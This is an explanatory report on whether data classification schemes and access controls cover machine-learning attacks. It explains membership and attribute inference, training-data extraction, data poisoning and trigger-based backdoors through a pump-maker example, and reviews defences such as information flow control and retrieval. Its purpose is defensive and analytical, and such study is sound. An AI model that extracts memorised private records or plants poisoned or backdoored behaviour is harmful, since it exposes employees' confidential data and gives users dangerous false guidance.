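# Whether data classification schemes cover inference attacks and poisoning of machine learning systems

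## Data classification, and how attacks on machine learning differ from a data leak

Data classification means sorting information into levels by the harm that its exposure or corruption would do, and attaching handling rules to each level. The levels and their rules together form a data classification scheme. Governments use levels such as confidential, secret and top secret, while companies more often use public, internal and confidential. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), a draft report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes data classification as the process by which an organisation characterises its data assets with persistent labels.

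Machine learning systems are vulnerable to inference attacks, which extract protected information from a model's answers, and to poisoning, which corrupts a model through its training data. Both are very different from the theft of a document. Classification schemes developed around documents that people open, copy and send, and specialists disagree about whether labels and access controls can also govern a model trained on those documents.

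### How a classification scheme works

In most organisations the author of a document picks its level from a short menu, and an "owner" (for personnel files, the head of personnel) answers for the choice. Nobody has time to label decades of old files by hand, so companies also buy software that scans for telltale content such as bank details. NIST put out draft guidance on such tools, *Data Classification Practices*, for comment until 30 March 2026. It deals with unstructured data, meaning letters, slides and emails as opposed to the columns of a database. Whoever or whatever makes the choice, the outcome is a sensitivity label: a mark on a document or record that states its level or the people who may read it. (Machine learning has its own use of "label", for the right answer attached to a training example. Here the word always means a sensitivity label.)

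The classification level determines the handling rules. A NIST project set out to develop practices for defining both the classifications and the "data handling rulesets" that go with them. AWS's *Data classification overview* gives the usual principle that each level carries a baseline set of security controls in proportion to the risk. A public manual may go on the website, while an internal file stays on company systems. The rules for a confidential file may require encryption, forbid forwarding and set a date for destruction.

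Access control determines which users may read or change which items. When someone tries to open a file, the system identifies the user, looks up what that person or their role may do with the file, allows or refuses the request, and logs it. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) takes the standard for access control from Saltzer and Schroeder's principles for secure computer systems. Their principle of complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

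Security specialists sort the harms by which of three properties they damage. Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Integrity means that nobody has altered or corrupted it without authority, and availability means that its users can access it promptly and reliably. A salary table loses confidentiality when a rival reads it, integrity when someone changes a figure without permission, and availability when the server fails on payday. A label such as "confidential" concerns only confidentiality, though some schemes, including the US federal one, rate information on all three properties.

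David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known formal statement of the confidentiality side in the 1970s, at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force. Every user, and every program running on a user's behalf, has a clearance, and every item has a level. Under the first rule, "no reading up", a user may read an item only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the item's level, so an engineer with internal clearance cannot open a confidential personnel file. Under the second, "no writing down", a user may write to an item only if the item's level is at least as high as the user's own, so a personnel officer working at the confidential level cannot save text into an internal project file. The writing rule is needed because the officer might be careless, or might unknowingly run a program that copies what it reads, and the reading rule alone would not prevent a leak in either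 case.

Together, the two rules allow information to flow only upwards. They do not protect integrity, because they let the engineer write into a confidential file that he may not read, and so corrupt it. Kenneth Biba later addressed this gap by reversing the rules. Most companies do not enforce the writing rule. Ordinary office software lets the personnel officer paste a salary into an internal memo, and the company relies on policy, training and perhaps a scanner on outgoing mail to prevent this.

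### How a model takes in documents

Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps wants an assistant to answer its employees' questions. It takes an existing language model, a program that generates text by predicting one word after another, and trains it further on three sets of documents. The product manuals are public. The project files are internal, and any employee may read them and many may edit them. The personnel files are confidential and open only to the personnel department. Every employee may question the assistant. A cautious company would leave out the personnel files, but this example includes them to make the difficulty clear.

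What training changes is the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of how to govern machine learning, give the standard procedure. The developers run a batch of training examples through the model, measure the error with a loss function L, and shift each weight w a little in the direction that reduces the error:

w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

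Here η is a step size that the developers choose. The procedure repeats over many batches. A manual and a disciplinary letter therefore change the same weights, and no weight belongs to either document. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on an existing model with a smaller, often private dataset. When an employee later asks a question, the computer runs the words through the weights and produces an answer without opening any file.

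In retrieval, the documents stay out of the model's weights. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the relevant documents and places them in the model's input. The documents remain labelled files, so the company can check the user's permissions before the program adds anything to the input. The company has to check at that point because, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks and defences, once a database row or a page of text is in the input, a user can sometimes obtain it word for word by asking.

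### The attacks

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If the pump maker had fine-tuned the assistant only on the files of employees under disciplinary review, an engineer who worked out that a colleague's file was in the training data would know of the review without reading the file. MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, a university lecture, gives a medical example in which every patient in the training set has HIV, so membership reveals the diagnosis. The harm depends on what membership implies. If the company had trained the assistant on every employee's file, the presence of one person's file would reveal almost nothing, although the presence of a particular warning letter might still reveal something.

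Attribute inference means working out an undisclosed fact about a person or organisation from other data or from a model's answers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe the narrow form as filling in the missing values of a partly known record. For example, the engineer supplies a colleague's job title, site and start date, and uses the assistant's answers to estimate the colleague's salary. The wider form does not require a personnel file. The engineer might ask the assistant to compare internal project schedules and conclude from them that the company is about to close a plant.

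Training-data extraction means getting a model to output records it was trained on. The engineer types the standard opening of an appraisal letter, and the assistant continues with the text of a real one. This is possible because of memorisation, which means that a model retains particular training records closely enough for someone to reproduce them. A model can also output memorised records with no attacker present. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a model that memorises credit card numbers and later offers one while completing a sentence about credit cards.

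Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, an employee who can edit project files could add several pages that give the wrong pressure limit for a valve. After the next round of fine-tuning, the assistant would repeat the wrong limit to everyone who asks. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish this targeted poisoning from attacks that degrade the model's overall performance until it is useless, which is a loss of availability.

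A backdoor is misbehaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The same employee could write pages in which the wrong limit always appears next to an odd phrase, such as "per revision K". The assistant would then pass every test that lacked the phrase, but give the dangerous figure whenever the phrase occurred. The attacker needs to influence both the training data and the later question, although an innocent colleague could supply the trigger by copying the phrase from a document.

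### Comparison with a leak

In a classic leak, someone gets a copy of a protected file and passes it on. The table compares such a leak with the attacks on the company's assistant.

| | Classic leak | Membership or attribute inference | Training-data extraction | Poisoning or backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker takes or changes | A copy of a file | A fact | The text of a training record | The model's behaviour |
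| Does a labelled file move? | Yes | No | No, but its text reappears in an answer without the label | Only into the training set, by the usual route |
| Does the attacker need unauthorised access? | Often, unless the attacker is an insider | No, the right to ask questions is enough | No, the right to ask questions is enough | No, the right to contribute data is enough |
| What would a log show? | A named account opening or copying a named file | Questions, perhaps unusually many | Questions, and the leaked text if the log keeps answers | An ordinary edit |
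| Can the company undo the damage? | It can close the gap but not recall the copy | It can retrain without the record but not recall the fact | It can retrain without the record but not recall the text | It can restore clean data and retrain, if it finds the bad pages |

The row on access overstates how well access control prevents classic leaks, since many come from people who are allowed to read the file. But a leaked file has to move, and an investigator can check who opened it last. An inference attack leaves little such evidence. According to *Machine learning principles*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), many such attacks involve querying a model repeatedly, often much faster than a typical user would. A company can watch for rapid queries and slow them down, but a patient attacker can stay under any threshold, and a single well-chosen prompt may be enough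 to extract a letter the model has memorised. If the attacker has a copy of the model's weights, the company's log won't record any of the queries. MIT's lecture considers a hospital that publishes a patient-risk model for other hospitals to download, after which anyone can probe it on a private machine.

Poisoning is even harder to see in a log, because datasets change all the time for good reasons. NCSC warns that this makes malicious changes difficult to tell from legitimate updates, and advises keeping versions so that the owner can return to a known good state. This restores the data, but the model must also be retrained, and any advice it gave in the meantime can't be taken back.

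It is somewhat doubtful that a model can be repaired with less computation than retraining takes. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen records from a trained model. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish exact methods, which retrain from scratch or from a saved checkpoint, from approximate ones, which adjust the existing weights with less computation but weaker guarantees. They also cite attacks that recovered supposedly unlearned data. Papernot judged in 2018 that defenders had the advantage against backdoors, since it was often easier to remove a planted association than to plant one robustly. Seven years later, Vassilev and colleagues cite backdoors that persisted through further fine-tuning and additional safety training. A company that finds a backdoor should probably not count on the next fine-tuning run to remove it.

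### Authorised queries and permitted contributions

An authorised query can disclose confidential information because the system checks permissions at two separate times and never connects the checks. When the company fine-tuned the assistant, the system correctly allowed the training program to read the personnel files. When the engineer asks a question, the system correctly confirms that engineers may use the assistant. Neither check determines whether this engineer may learn what the personnel files contributed to this particular answer. Papernot extends complete mediation to machine learning by calling for access control on the model and on its predictions. A company could follow that advice fully and still have the problem, because the access control applies to use of the model as a whole.

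Better protection of the files during training would not help either. Cryptographic methods can keep training data secret even from the computers doing the training, but Vassilev and colleagues observe that a model trained this way may still leak, because the attacker works from the finished model's answers. Companies can limit what those answers contain. NCSC recommends giving each role only the detail it needs and reserving numerical scores for trusted maintainers. This makes an attack more laborious, but NCSC grants that some techniques work from the output alone.

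Bell and LaPadula's rules, applied strictly, would have caught the mistake. A program that reads confidential files runs at the confidential level. If it produces weights that the company then opens to every employee, it has written to a lower level, which the rules forbid. The strict remedy is to mark the weights confidential, but then nobody outside the personnel department may use the assistant, not even an engineer looking up a pressure limit from a public manual. Few companies would accept that restriction.

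An employee with permission to edit a project file can still corrupt training data, because access control doesn't verify that what the employee writes is true. The label "internal" specifies who may read the file, not how reliable it is. A false figure in an ordinary file misleads the people who open it, but in training data it can mislead everyone who uses the model, including people who don't know the file exists.

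The documented cases fit this pattern, since in each one the attackers used a channel that was open to them. Vassilev and colleagues describe three. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users poisoned it in less than a day of conversation. Attackers sent millions of emails to mistrain Gmail's spam filter. Contributors to VirusTotal, a service that pools suspected malware, submitted near-copies of a ransomware family so that it would be misclassified. Few such cases are documented, and Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because it requires control over training. All three systems also kept learning from what the public sent in, whereas the pump maker's assistant learns only from the company's own files. That leaves fewer possible attackers, all of them employees, and access control can reduce their number further. Access control does not protect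 the base model that the company started from, whose training text came from outside and never carried the company's labels.

### Three views and four questions

One view is that existing schemes already cover these attacks and the pump maker failed to apply its own. On this view, a model is an information asset like any other. Its owner can give it the highest label among its training data (a rule known as the high-water mark), rate the data for integrity as well as secrecy, and restrict who may query the model and who may edit its training data. NCSC's statement that a model is "a representation of the data on which it was trained" gives this view some support. However, the same guidance suggests recording a sensitivity level for each dataset but does not suggest recording one for models, so the owner has to apply the data's level to the model.

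Others think that labels can govern a model only if developers build the model around them. They propose training separate parts of the model on data of different levels, or keeping restricted documents out of the weights and supplying them by retrieval, so that an answer draws only on material the asker may read.

The opposing view is that data labels are the wrong tool for preventing these attacks. A label applies to one item, but an inference attack exposes a fact that may not appear in any single item, and poisoning works through an item that is correctly labeled. Protection would then have to act on the computation, as differential privacy does by setting a mathematical limit on how much one record, or one person's records, can change the output.

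Four questions divide these views:

1. Does a trained model contain the records it learned from? If it does, there is good reason to treat the weights as a copy of the personnel files. If it mostly holds general patterns, the high-water mark locks away a great deal to protect very little.
2. Can someone infer sensitive facts from data with no sensitive label? If the plant closure follows from internal schedules alone, then no care over the confidential files will keep it secret.
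3. Can one model follow permissions that differ by user and change over time? The engineer and the personnel officer put questions to the same assistant, and either may change jobs next month.
4. Do integrity ratings and provenance checks, which trace where data came from and who changed it, stop poisoning? They would have to catch a false page written by an employee with every right to write it.

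## The case that existing schemes already cover these attacks

A trained model is a file of numbers, so the pump maker can label it, encrypt it, log its use and decide who has access, as it does with a salary table. On this view, the company erred by training a model on confidential files and opening it to every employee without classifying it first. Office workers have long made the same mistake with summaries and spreadsheets made from confidential files, and organisations already have rules, trained staff and audits to deal with it.

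A label such as "confidential" does nothing against poisoning, so the best argument that existing schemes cover these attacks starts from the US federal scheme, which rates the harm from corrupted information as well as the harm from disclosure.

### The federal rating method

US agencies rate their unclassified information under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199. For each type of information, the agency estimates how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability. It rates each as low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. The result is a security category (SC) with three entries:

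SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

The standard lets an agency rate public information "not applicable" for confidentiality but not for integrity, so the agency must still consider what would happen if someone altered a public page.

A computer system usually holds several types of information, and its rating for each of the three properties is the highest among them, known as the high-water mark. The standard gives the example of a power plant. Its sensor readings need no confidentiality but rate high for integrity and availability, while its administrative records rate low on all three. The control system that holds both therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a breach could also disclose how the system itself works. A system can therefore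 deserve a higher rating than any of the information stored in it, which helps anyone applying the method to a model.

Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008) set out the procedure for rating a system in NIST Special Publication 800-60, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*. An agency lists the types of information it handles, looks up provisional ratings in a catalogue, adjusts them to its own circumstances, and then assigns the highest ratings to the system. An agency may raise a rating because of aggregation, since information that is harmless in small amounts may be sensitive in bulk. The catalogue has no entry for the weights of a trained model, so the owner has to work out that rating.

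### The method applied to the pump maker

A private company need not follow the federal method, but nothing prevents it from doing so. The pump maker might arrive at these ratings:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product manuals | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Project files | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Personnel files | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
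| Training data as a whole | Moderate | High | Moderate |

The manuals get the highest integrity rating because a wrong pressure limit could kill someone. The company labels them "public", which does not reflect this danger. A false figure in a project file is less dangerous because engineers normally review a design before anyone builds it. The personnel files rate moderate for confidentiality because a leaked disciplinary letter could seriously harm the employee. Each entry in the bottom row is the highest rating in its column.

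The company then applies the ratings in the bottom row to the model and reviews them. Aggregation may justify raising confidentiality to high, because a stolen letter harms one employee, while someone who learns to extract letters from the model may obtain hundreds. Integrity stays high because people will act on the pressure limits the assistant gives without checking the manual. The moderate rating for availability looks too strict, since employees could still open the files if the assistant failed, but under the high-water mark, a system's rating cannot be lower than that of any information it holds.

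A companion standard, FIPS 200, sets a system's overall level at the highest of its three ratings, so the assistant counts as a high-impact system and needs the strictest of NIST's baseline sets of controls. That set includes change control, integrity checks and separation of duties, which prevents one person from both making and approving a change. Under these controls, an employee who slips a false page into a project file could no longer get it into the training data alone. The page would be moving from a system with a moderate integrity rating into one with a high rating, so someone else would have to approve it.

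This is the best argument that classification can deal with poisoning, though it depends on the second person noticing the false figure. The rating measures the damage a corrupted page would do, not how far anyone should trust the page's author. NIST also intends the categories to be used with information about threats and vulnerabilities when assessing risk. A company that rated its model correctly would still have to find out whether an engineer could extract a letter from it.

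The method is also useful before training begins. If the pump maker leaves out the personnel files, the highest remaining confidentiality rating is low, and the company can reasonably open the assistant to all its employees. The integrity rating remains high because the manuals are still included. Checking the table before training would have taken a few minutes, required no new technology, and prevented the worst disclosures in the example.

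### How the attacks line up with the ratings

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives this view some further support because it sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, in much the same terms as the federal ratings. Membership inference and the reconstruction of training data compromise privacy, which corresponds to confidentiality in the federal ratings. Poisoning that makes a model useless attacks availability, while targeted poisoning and backdoors violate integrity. An official who has filled in the three ratings has therefore already considered the harm each of these attacks would do.

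The correspondence is incomplete. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add a further objective, misuse, in which an attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on what the model will do. A person who persuades a public chatbot to explain how to make a weapon has not necessarily read a protected record or altered anything, and none of the three ratings fits the harm well. Privacy in the taxonomy is also somewhat broader than the secrecy of records, because it includes property inference, in which the attacker learns a general fact about the training data, such as the proportion of employees under disciplinary review. No single personnel file states that proportion, so the owner would have to think of it and rate it separately.

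Classifying an attack correctly does little to stop it. An inference attack uses questions the attacker is permitted to ask, so a label on the data can block it only if the owner also applies that label to the model or its answers.

### What the security agencies recommend

Official guidance partly makes that extension. In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cyber-defence agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK jointly advise organisations to classify data by sensitivity and to set encryption and access controls accordingly. They add that the output of an AI system should generally have the same classification as its input data, "rather than creating a separate set of guardrails".

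How much this rule covers depends on what "input data" means. If the phrase includes training data, then everything the pump maker's assistant writes is confidential, even a pressure limit it learned from a public manual. If it means only what the model reads while answering, the rule covers a personnel file supplied by retrieval but not one used in fine-tuning. The guidance as a whole concerns data used both to train and to operate AI systems, which supports the wider reading, but the sentence itself is ambiguous.

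The rule also applies to outputs and does not mention the weights. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an employee who isn't allowed to read any of a model's answers has no use for the model. But an attacker who copies the weights can generate answers on a private machine, where nobody will label them. A company that follows the rule should therefore label the weights file as well.

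NSA and its partners list classification with access control as one of ten recommended practices. The others include provenance records, digital signatures on every dataset revision, encryption, secure deletion and regular risk assessments. The agencies include differential privacy among techniques for protecting privacy, but caution that stronger protection against membership inference can reduce accuracy. They also warn of model inversion, in which an attacker studies a model's outputs to reconstruct details of its training data. The document devotes far more space to measures against poisoned data than to classification, which it covers in one paragraph. The guidance is good evidence that security agencies consider classification relevant to AI systems, but it offers little evidence that they consider it sufficient.

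### Derivative classification and classification by compilation

FIPS 199 does not cover national security secrets. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, governs them and contains two rules about material derived from other material.

Derivative classification applies when someone incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it in a new form. An analyst who summarises two secret reports carries their markings over to the summary rather than deciding afresh whether it is secret. She also lists the reports as her sources and gives the summary the later of their declassification dates. The order defines information as knowledge or documentary material in any physical form, so its rules are not limited to paper or text.

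One could reasonably treat a model the same way. If someone can get a model to reproduce part of a secret report, the weights hold that part in a new form. The model would then take the highest marking among its training documents, the training manifest would serve as the list of sources, and the model would stay classified until the last source was declassified. This might take decades for a model trained on a million reports, but an archive of the same reports would stay classified for just as long.

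The order fits models less well in its details. It requires authors to mark which portions of a document are classified, so that readers can tell which paragraphs are safe to share. An analyst can do this because she knows which report each sentence of her summary came from. A model's weights cannot be divided this way, because every training document adjusted the same numbers. It is also doubtful that a model contains classified information if it learned only the layout and tone of secret reports. An agency can avoid this dispute by cautiously classifying every model trained on classified data, but the label would then record how developers made the model rather than what it retains.

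Under the rule on compilation, an agency may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship. That association must itself meet the standards for classification, and the separate items must not already reveal it. For example, a base's fuel orders, cancelled holidays and delivery dates might each be harmless but together disclose a coming deployment. The pump maker's internal schedules, from which an engineer works out that a plant will close, are a commercial equivalent. The rule fits attribute inference better than any label on a single document does, because it covers secrets that exist only in the combination.

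A training set is a collection, and it would make little sense to classify the set but not a model that helps people find connections in it. But the rule depends on an official noticing the connection in advance and describing the damage that disclosing it would do. An official can do this for ten schedules, but nobody can list everything that a capable model might help a user work out from ten million documents. The order gives agencies the authority to classify a model built from unclassified material, but little help in recognising when they should.

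### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

These questions became more pressing in March 2026, when MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models in classified settings could previously read secret material but were not trained on it. Training would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights.

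Under the plan, an accredited data centre would hold both a copy of a company's model and the classified data. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the models on unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images. The attraction, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military*, is that such models could give more accurate and detailed responses, for instance about situations that resemble past events unknown to the public.

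Brandon Stackpole, a US Army programme manager, argues for this kind of training in *Building a Specialized GPT*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. In his account, a general model learns first from unclassified military text and then from classified libraries inside an air-gapped system, which has no connection to outside networks. Cleared analysts correct and rank its answers. Stackpole trusts the closed network and the choice of data rather than the model. His approach applies the high-water mark physically, since the whole installation operates at the level of its most secret contents.

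An air gap is a strong defence against outsiders, who cannot query a model they cannot reach. To prevent invented answers, Stackpole would also forbid the model to answer from memory and require it to find and cite a classified document each time. This safeguard weakens the case for training, because there is less reason to put facts into the weights if the model has to retrieve them from documents anyway.

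The air gap also does nothing to separate the people inside it. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe for the Pentagon's most*, reports this objection from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. An analyst who works on Iraq should not see reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If every analyst's assistant had learned all of an agency's secrets, Raymond argues, "compartmentalization goes out the window", and the Iraq analyst could ask for the real names of sources in Asia. Raymond now runs a company that prepares files for retrieval systems, so he has a commercial interest in the alternative, but the problem he describes is real. The safeguards in The Decoder's account cover the data centre, the ownership of data and the companies' staff, but not which of the department's own employees may question the finished model.

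A strict defender of existing rules has an answer to Raymond. Secret information carries a level L and often a set of compartments C, which are subject areas that only named people may enter. Under the high-water mark, a model trained on n documents takes the label

(max(L₁, …, Lₙ), C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ)

and a user may question it only with a clearance at or above that level and access to every compartment in the union. A model trained on top-secret Iraq and China reports carries both compartments. The rule would refuse an Iraq analyst who holds only one of them, so she could not ask about sources in Asia. On this reasoning the danger comes from a department that trains one model on everything and then waives the rule so that enough people can use it.

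Later announcements have mostly concerned using models rather than training them. The War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to deploy AI on its classified networks. The approval covers networks for secret data and the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in September that the military version of ChatGPT, which service members may use for sensitive but unclassified work, keeps data within its own environment and does not use it for training.

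### The cost of a strict label

Anyone who accepts this view in full must restrict the model to people cleared for all of its training data. This restriction protects the owner against inference attacks. A personnel officer who is allowed to read every record in the training set can still extract one from the model, but will learn nothing forbidden unless the records together reveal more than the officer is entitled to know.

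The pump maker would lose most of the assistant's value, since only the personnel department could use it. If outputs carry the model's label too, a personnel officer could not forward a pressure limit to a customer until someone had formally lowered that answer's label, even though the same figure appears in a manual on the company's website. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the general dilemma to German as a "Catch-22", because a model that learns enough to be useful has learned too much, and one that learns less cannot do its job.

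Owners can reduce the cost by training a separate model for each group of users, but they then have to pay for every model and keep each one up to date. The Pentagon's recent experience suggests that the updates could be expensive. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had moved about 90% of the classified work it ran on Anthropic's models to other companies' models by September, according to Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering. Michael also said that the leading model changes every month. A department that had trained its models on secrets would have to repeat the training each time it changed supplier, and guard or destroy the old weights as carefully as the documents used to train them.

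The high-water mark also magnifies mistakes in the original labels. One harmless memo wrongly marked secret makes a whole model secret, while a sensitive file with no label leaves the model open to people who should not have it. Such mistakes are a practical concern even in the government that wrote these rules. In October 2026 the Pentagon started a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the department blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" in a memo.

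## The case that labels can govern a model built in separable parts

The high-water mark bars most of the pump maker's staff from using the assistant because training mixed every file into one set of weights. Some researchers blame the training rather than the labels. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, point out that developers typically ignore metadata, such as who may read a document, when they train a model. The pump maker's file server recorded that only the personnel department could open a warning letter, but the training program received just the text.

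Wutschitz and his co-authors, all at Microsoft, propose carrying a file's label through to the model's answer. Their method comes from information flow control, an older branch of computer security that tracks labels through a computation so that an output reaches only people cleared for everything that influenced it.

### Non-interference

The property they want is non-interference: data that a user may not read has no effect on what that user sees. To state it exactly, let D be the company's documents and let each document d carry a label ℓ(d), the set of people who may read it. For a group of users U, the permitted part of the collection is

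D_U = {d in D : U ⊆ ℓ(d)}

or in words, the documents that every member of the group may read. Adding a person to the group can shrink this set but never enlarge it. If an engineer and a personnel officer write a memo together, an assistant that helps them both may use the manuals and the project files, but not the personnel files.

Now let f(x, D, U) be the system's answer to a question x from the group U. The answer is partly random, since chance enters into both training and text generation. In Wutschitz and colleagues' definition, the system satisfies non-interference if, for every group U, every question x, every pair of collections D and D′, and every set of possible answers S,

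D_U = D′_U ⟹ Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

If two collections differ only in documents the group may not read, each answer must have exactly the same probability under both.

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether a colleague has received a warning letter. Let D be a personnel folder with the letter in it and D′ the same folder without it, everything else being equal. The engineer may read neither folder, so his permitted documents are identical in both cases, and so are the probabilities of every answer he could get. By Bayes' rule, an answer a then leaves his estimate where it was:

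Pr(D | a) / Pr(D′ | a) = Pr(D) / Pr(D′)

Membership inference therefore fails. Attribute inference fails for the same reason if D and D′ differ in the colleague's salary. The engineer could try to extract the letter, but its text would be no more likely to appear than if nobody had written it. Asking more questions doesn't help when the system computes every answer only from permitted files.

The guarantee covers only data the engineer is not allowed to read. If he can infer from the internal schedules, which he is allowed to read, that a plant will close, a non-interfering assistant could still help him reach that conclusion.

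An ordinary fine-tuned model fails the test because training on the warning letter changed its weights, if only slightly, and the definition allows no change. Differential privacy limits such changes but does not eliminate them, so Wutschitz and colleagues treat training with it as a form of declassification, a deliberate decision to permit more readers.

### Why separate models do not scale

Training a separate model for each set of permissions would achieve non-interference, because the engineer's model would never see a personnel file.

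Training a separate model for each combination of permissions can require too many models. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) divides the training data into m security domains. A user may have access to any subset of them, so a company might need up to 2^m models. The pump maker's three domains give eight combinations, one of which is the empty set and needs only the public base model. If the company splits its project files into 50 projects with separate teams, there are more than a million billion combinations.

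A company would need a model only for each combination that somebody holds, which is at most one per employee if each person uses the assistant alone. But a firm with a thousand employees could need hundreds of models, and would have to retrain some of them whenever a person changed team or a document changed label. *DOMBA*, a 2025 paper on the same problem, warns that separate models for each access level may have too little training data to be useful.

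Training one model per domain would cut the number of models to m, but an engineer who works on two projects would have to pick one model for each question. Tiwari and colleagues therefore looked for a way to train each domain once and combine the results when someone asks a question.

### One expert for each domain

Their design starts with a language model trained on public text. For each domain, the developers add a small block of new weights, called an adapter, to every layer and train only those weights on that domain's documents. The adapters for one domain together form an expert, and each document affects only its own domain's expert. Tiwari and colleagues also tried retraining larger parts of the model, up to all of it. Full retraining beat the adapters by at most 0.1%, so they chose the adapters, which have the fewest weights to train and store.

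For each question, a gating function picks the few experts most likely to help, three by default. Many language models already contain experts and a gate, but the gate usually learns from all the training data at once, which would break non-interference. A gate trained on the personnel files might send the engineer's question to a different project expert than it otherwise would, and the change in the answer would carry information about those files even though the personnel expert never ran.

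Tiwari and colleagues' gate considers only the domains the user may access. If the user states which project the question concerns, and has access to it, the gate consults a table of how well each expert predicts sample text from that project and takes the best of the permitted ones. Otherwise it compares the start of the user's text with each permitted domain. A separate language model turns the text into a list of 768 numbers, the gate measures how closely this list matches the average list for each domain n, and it then computes

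score(n) = φ(n) + λ · S(n)

Here φ(n) is the similarity, S(n) is the domain's share of the training samples, and λ sets the weight given to size. Size matters because an expert with more training data is often better even on text that resembles its domain less. S(n) includes only samples from permitted domains, since otherwise the score would depend on the size of the hidden ones.

A faster version of the gate, for very large numbers of domains, groups similar domains in advance and searches only the nearest group. It recomputes the centre of each group from permitted domains only, but it forms the groups from all domains. A change in the personnel files could in principle put two projects in different groups, and so change which experts the gate selects for an engineer. The effect would be very small, but the faster gate seems to fall short of the strict definition, and a cautious company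 could use the slower one.

The last step combines the chosen experts. Each one gives a probability for every possible next word, and the system averages these probabilities, giving expert j the weight

w_j = P_j(text so far) / Σ_i P_i(text so far)

where P_j is the probability that expert j assigns to the text so far. If the engineer is writing about a valve from one project, that project's expert will have predicted his wording best and will count for most. The weights depend only on permitted experts, so this step leaks nothing either.

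### Accuracy and cost

To test the design, Tiwari and colleagues treated 50 Reddit forums as security domains for one model (GPT-2) and 79 code repositories as domains for another (OPT). They then drew hundreds of random sets of permissions and measured accuracy by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually come next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

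The modular model's perplexity was about 38% lower than the public model's when every Reddit domain was permitted, and 11.5% lower on average when only one was. An ordinary model fine-tuned on all the forums, with no protection, had 48% lower perplexity than the public model. On code, the reduction was 44 to 62% for the modular model, depending on the programming language, and roughly 75% for the unprotected one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how many questions it answers correctly. The results still suggest that a company gives up a noticeable part of the benefit of private data to get the guarantee, but keeps most of that benefit.

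Users with access to many domains did almost as well when they couldn't use the one closest to their text, because related experts made up for most of the loss. Producing 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) took at most 1.9% longer, 10.6 seconds instead of 10.4. That figure assumes that three experts run at the same time on three processors, so the company needs more hardware to keep the delay this small. It could instead merge the three experts' weights and run the merged model once, but the best reduction in perplexity on the Reddit data then fell from 38% to 29%.

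Both models were small even by 2023 standards, and Reddit forums probably differ more in topic than a single pump maker's projects. The experiment shows that the method works, but not how much accuracy a company would lose with a current model and its own files.

### Retrieval as the alternative

Retrieval achieves non-interference more simply, provided that the search program searches only documents the user may read. In symbols, f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U), where D_U is the set of those documents and g is a single model trained on public text, so restricted files cannot influence the answer. Permission changes take effect at the next question, without retraining, and the assistant can list the documents it used.

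Wutschitz and colleagues compared four systems based on OpenAI's GPT-3. They used Elsevier journal articles and a collection of recent preprints, and treated each author as a user who could read only the articles they had written or co-written. Each system had to predict the rest of an abstract from its beginning. Training a separate model for every set of authors was too expensive, so the full comparison covers only 50 randomly chosen abstracts. The table gives perplexities for predictions from the first quarter of the abstract.

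| System | Satisfies non-interference? | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model without private data | Yes | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| One model fine-tuned on all articles | No | 9.97 | 13.5 |
| Separate model for each set of authors | Yes | 8.39 | 10.3 |
| Retrieval from the authors' own articles | Yes | 7.77 | 8.00 |

Retrieval did best on both collections, but the search was unusually easy because the authors' articles included the one whose abstract the model was completing. On the full test sets, Wutschitz and colleagues also limited retrieval to other articles by the same authors. Perplexity was then 9.50 on journal articles, against 10.5 for the public model, and 10.4 on preprints, against 12.1. This gain is smaller but more realistic for somebody starting a new document. Retrieving articles by a randomly chosen author made the predictions slightly worse than retrieving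 none.

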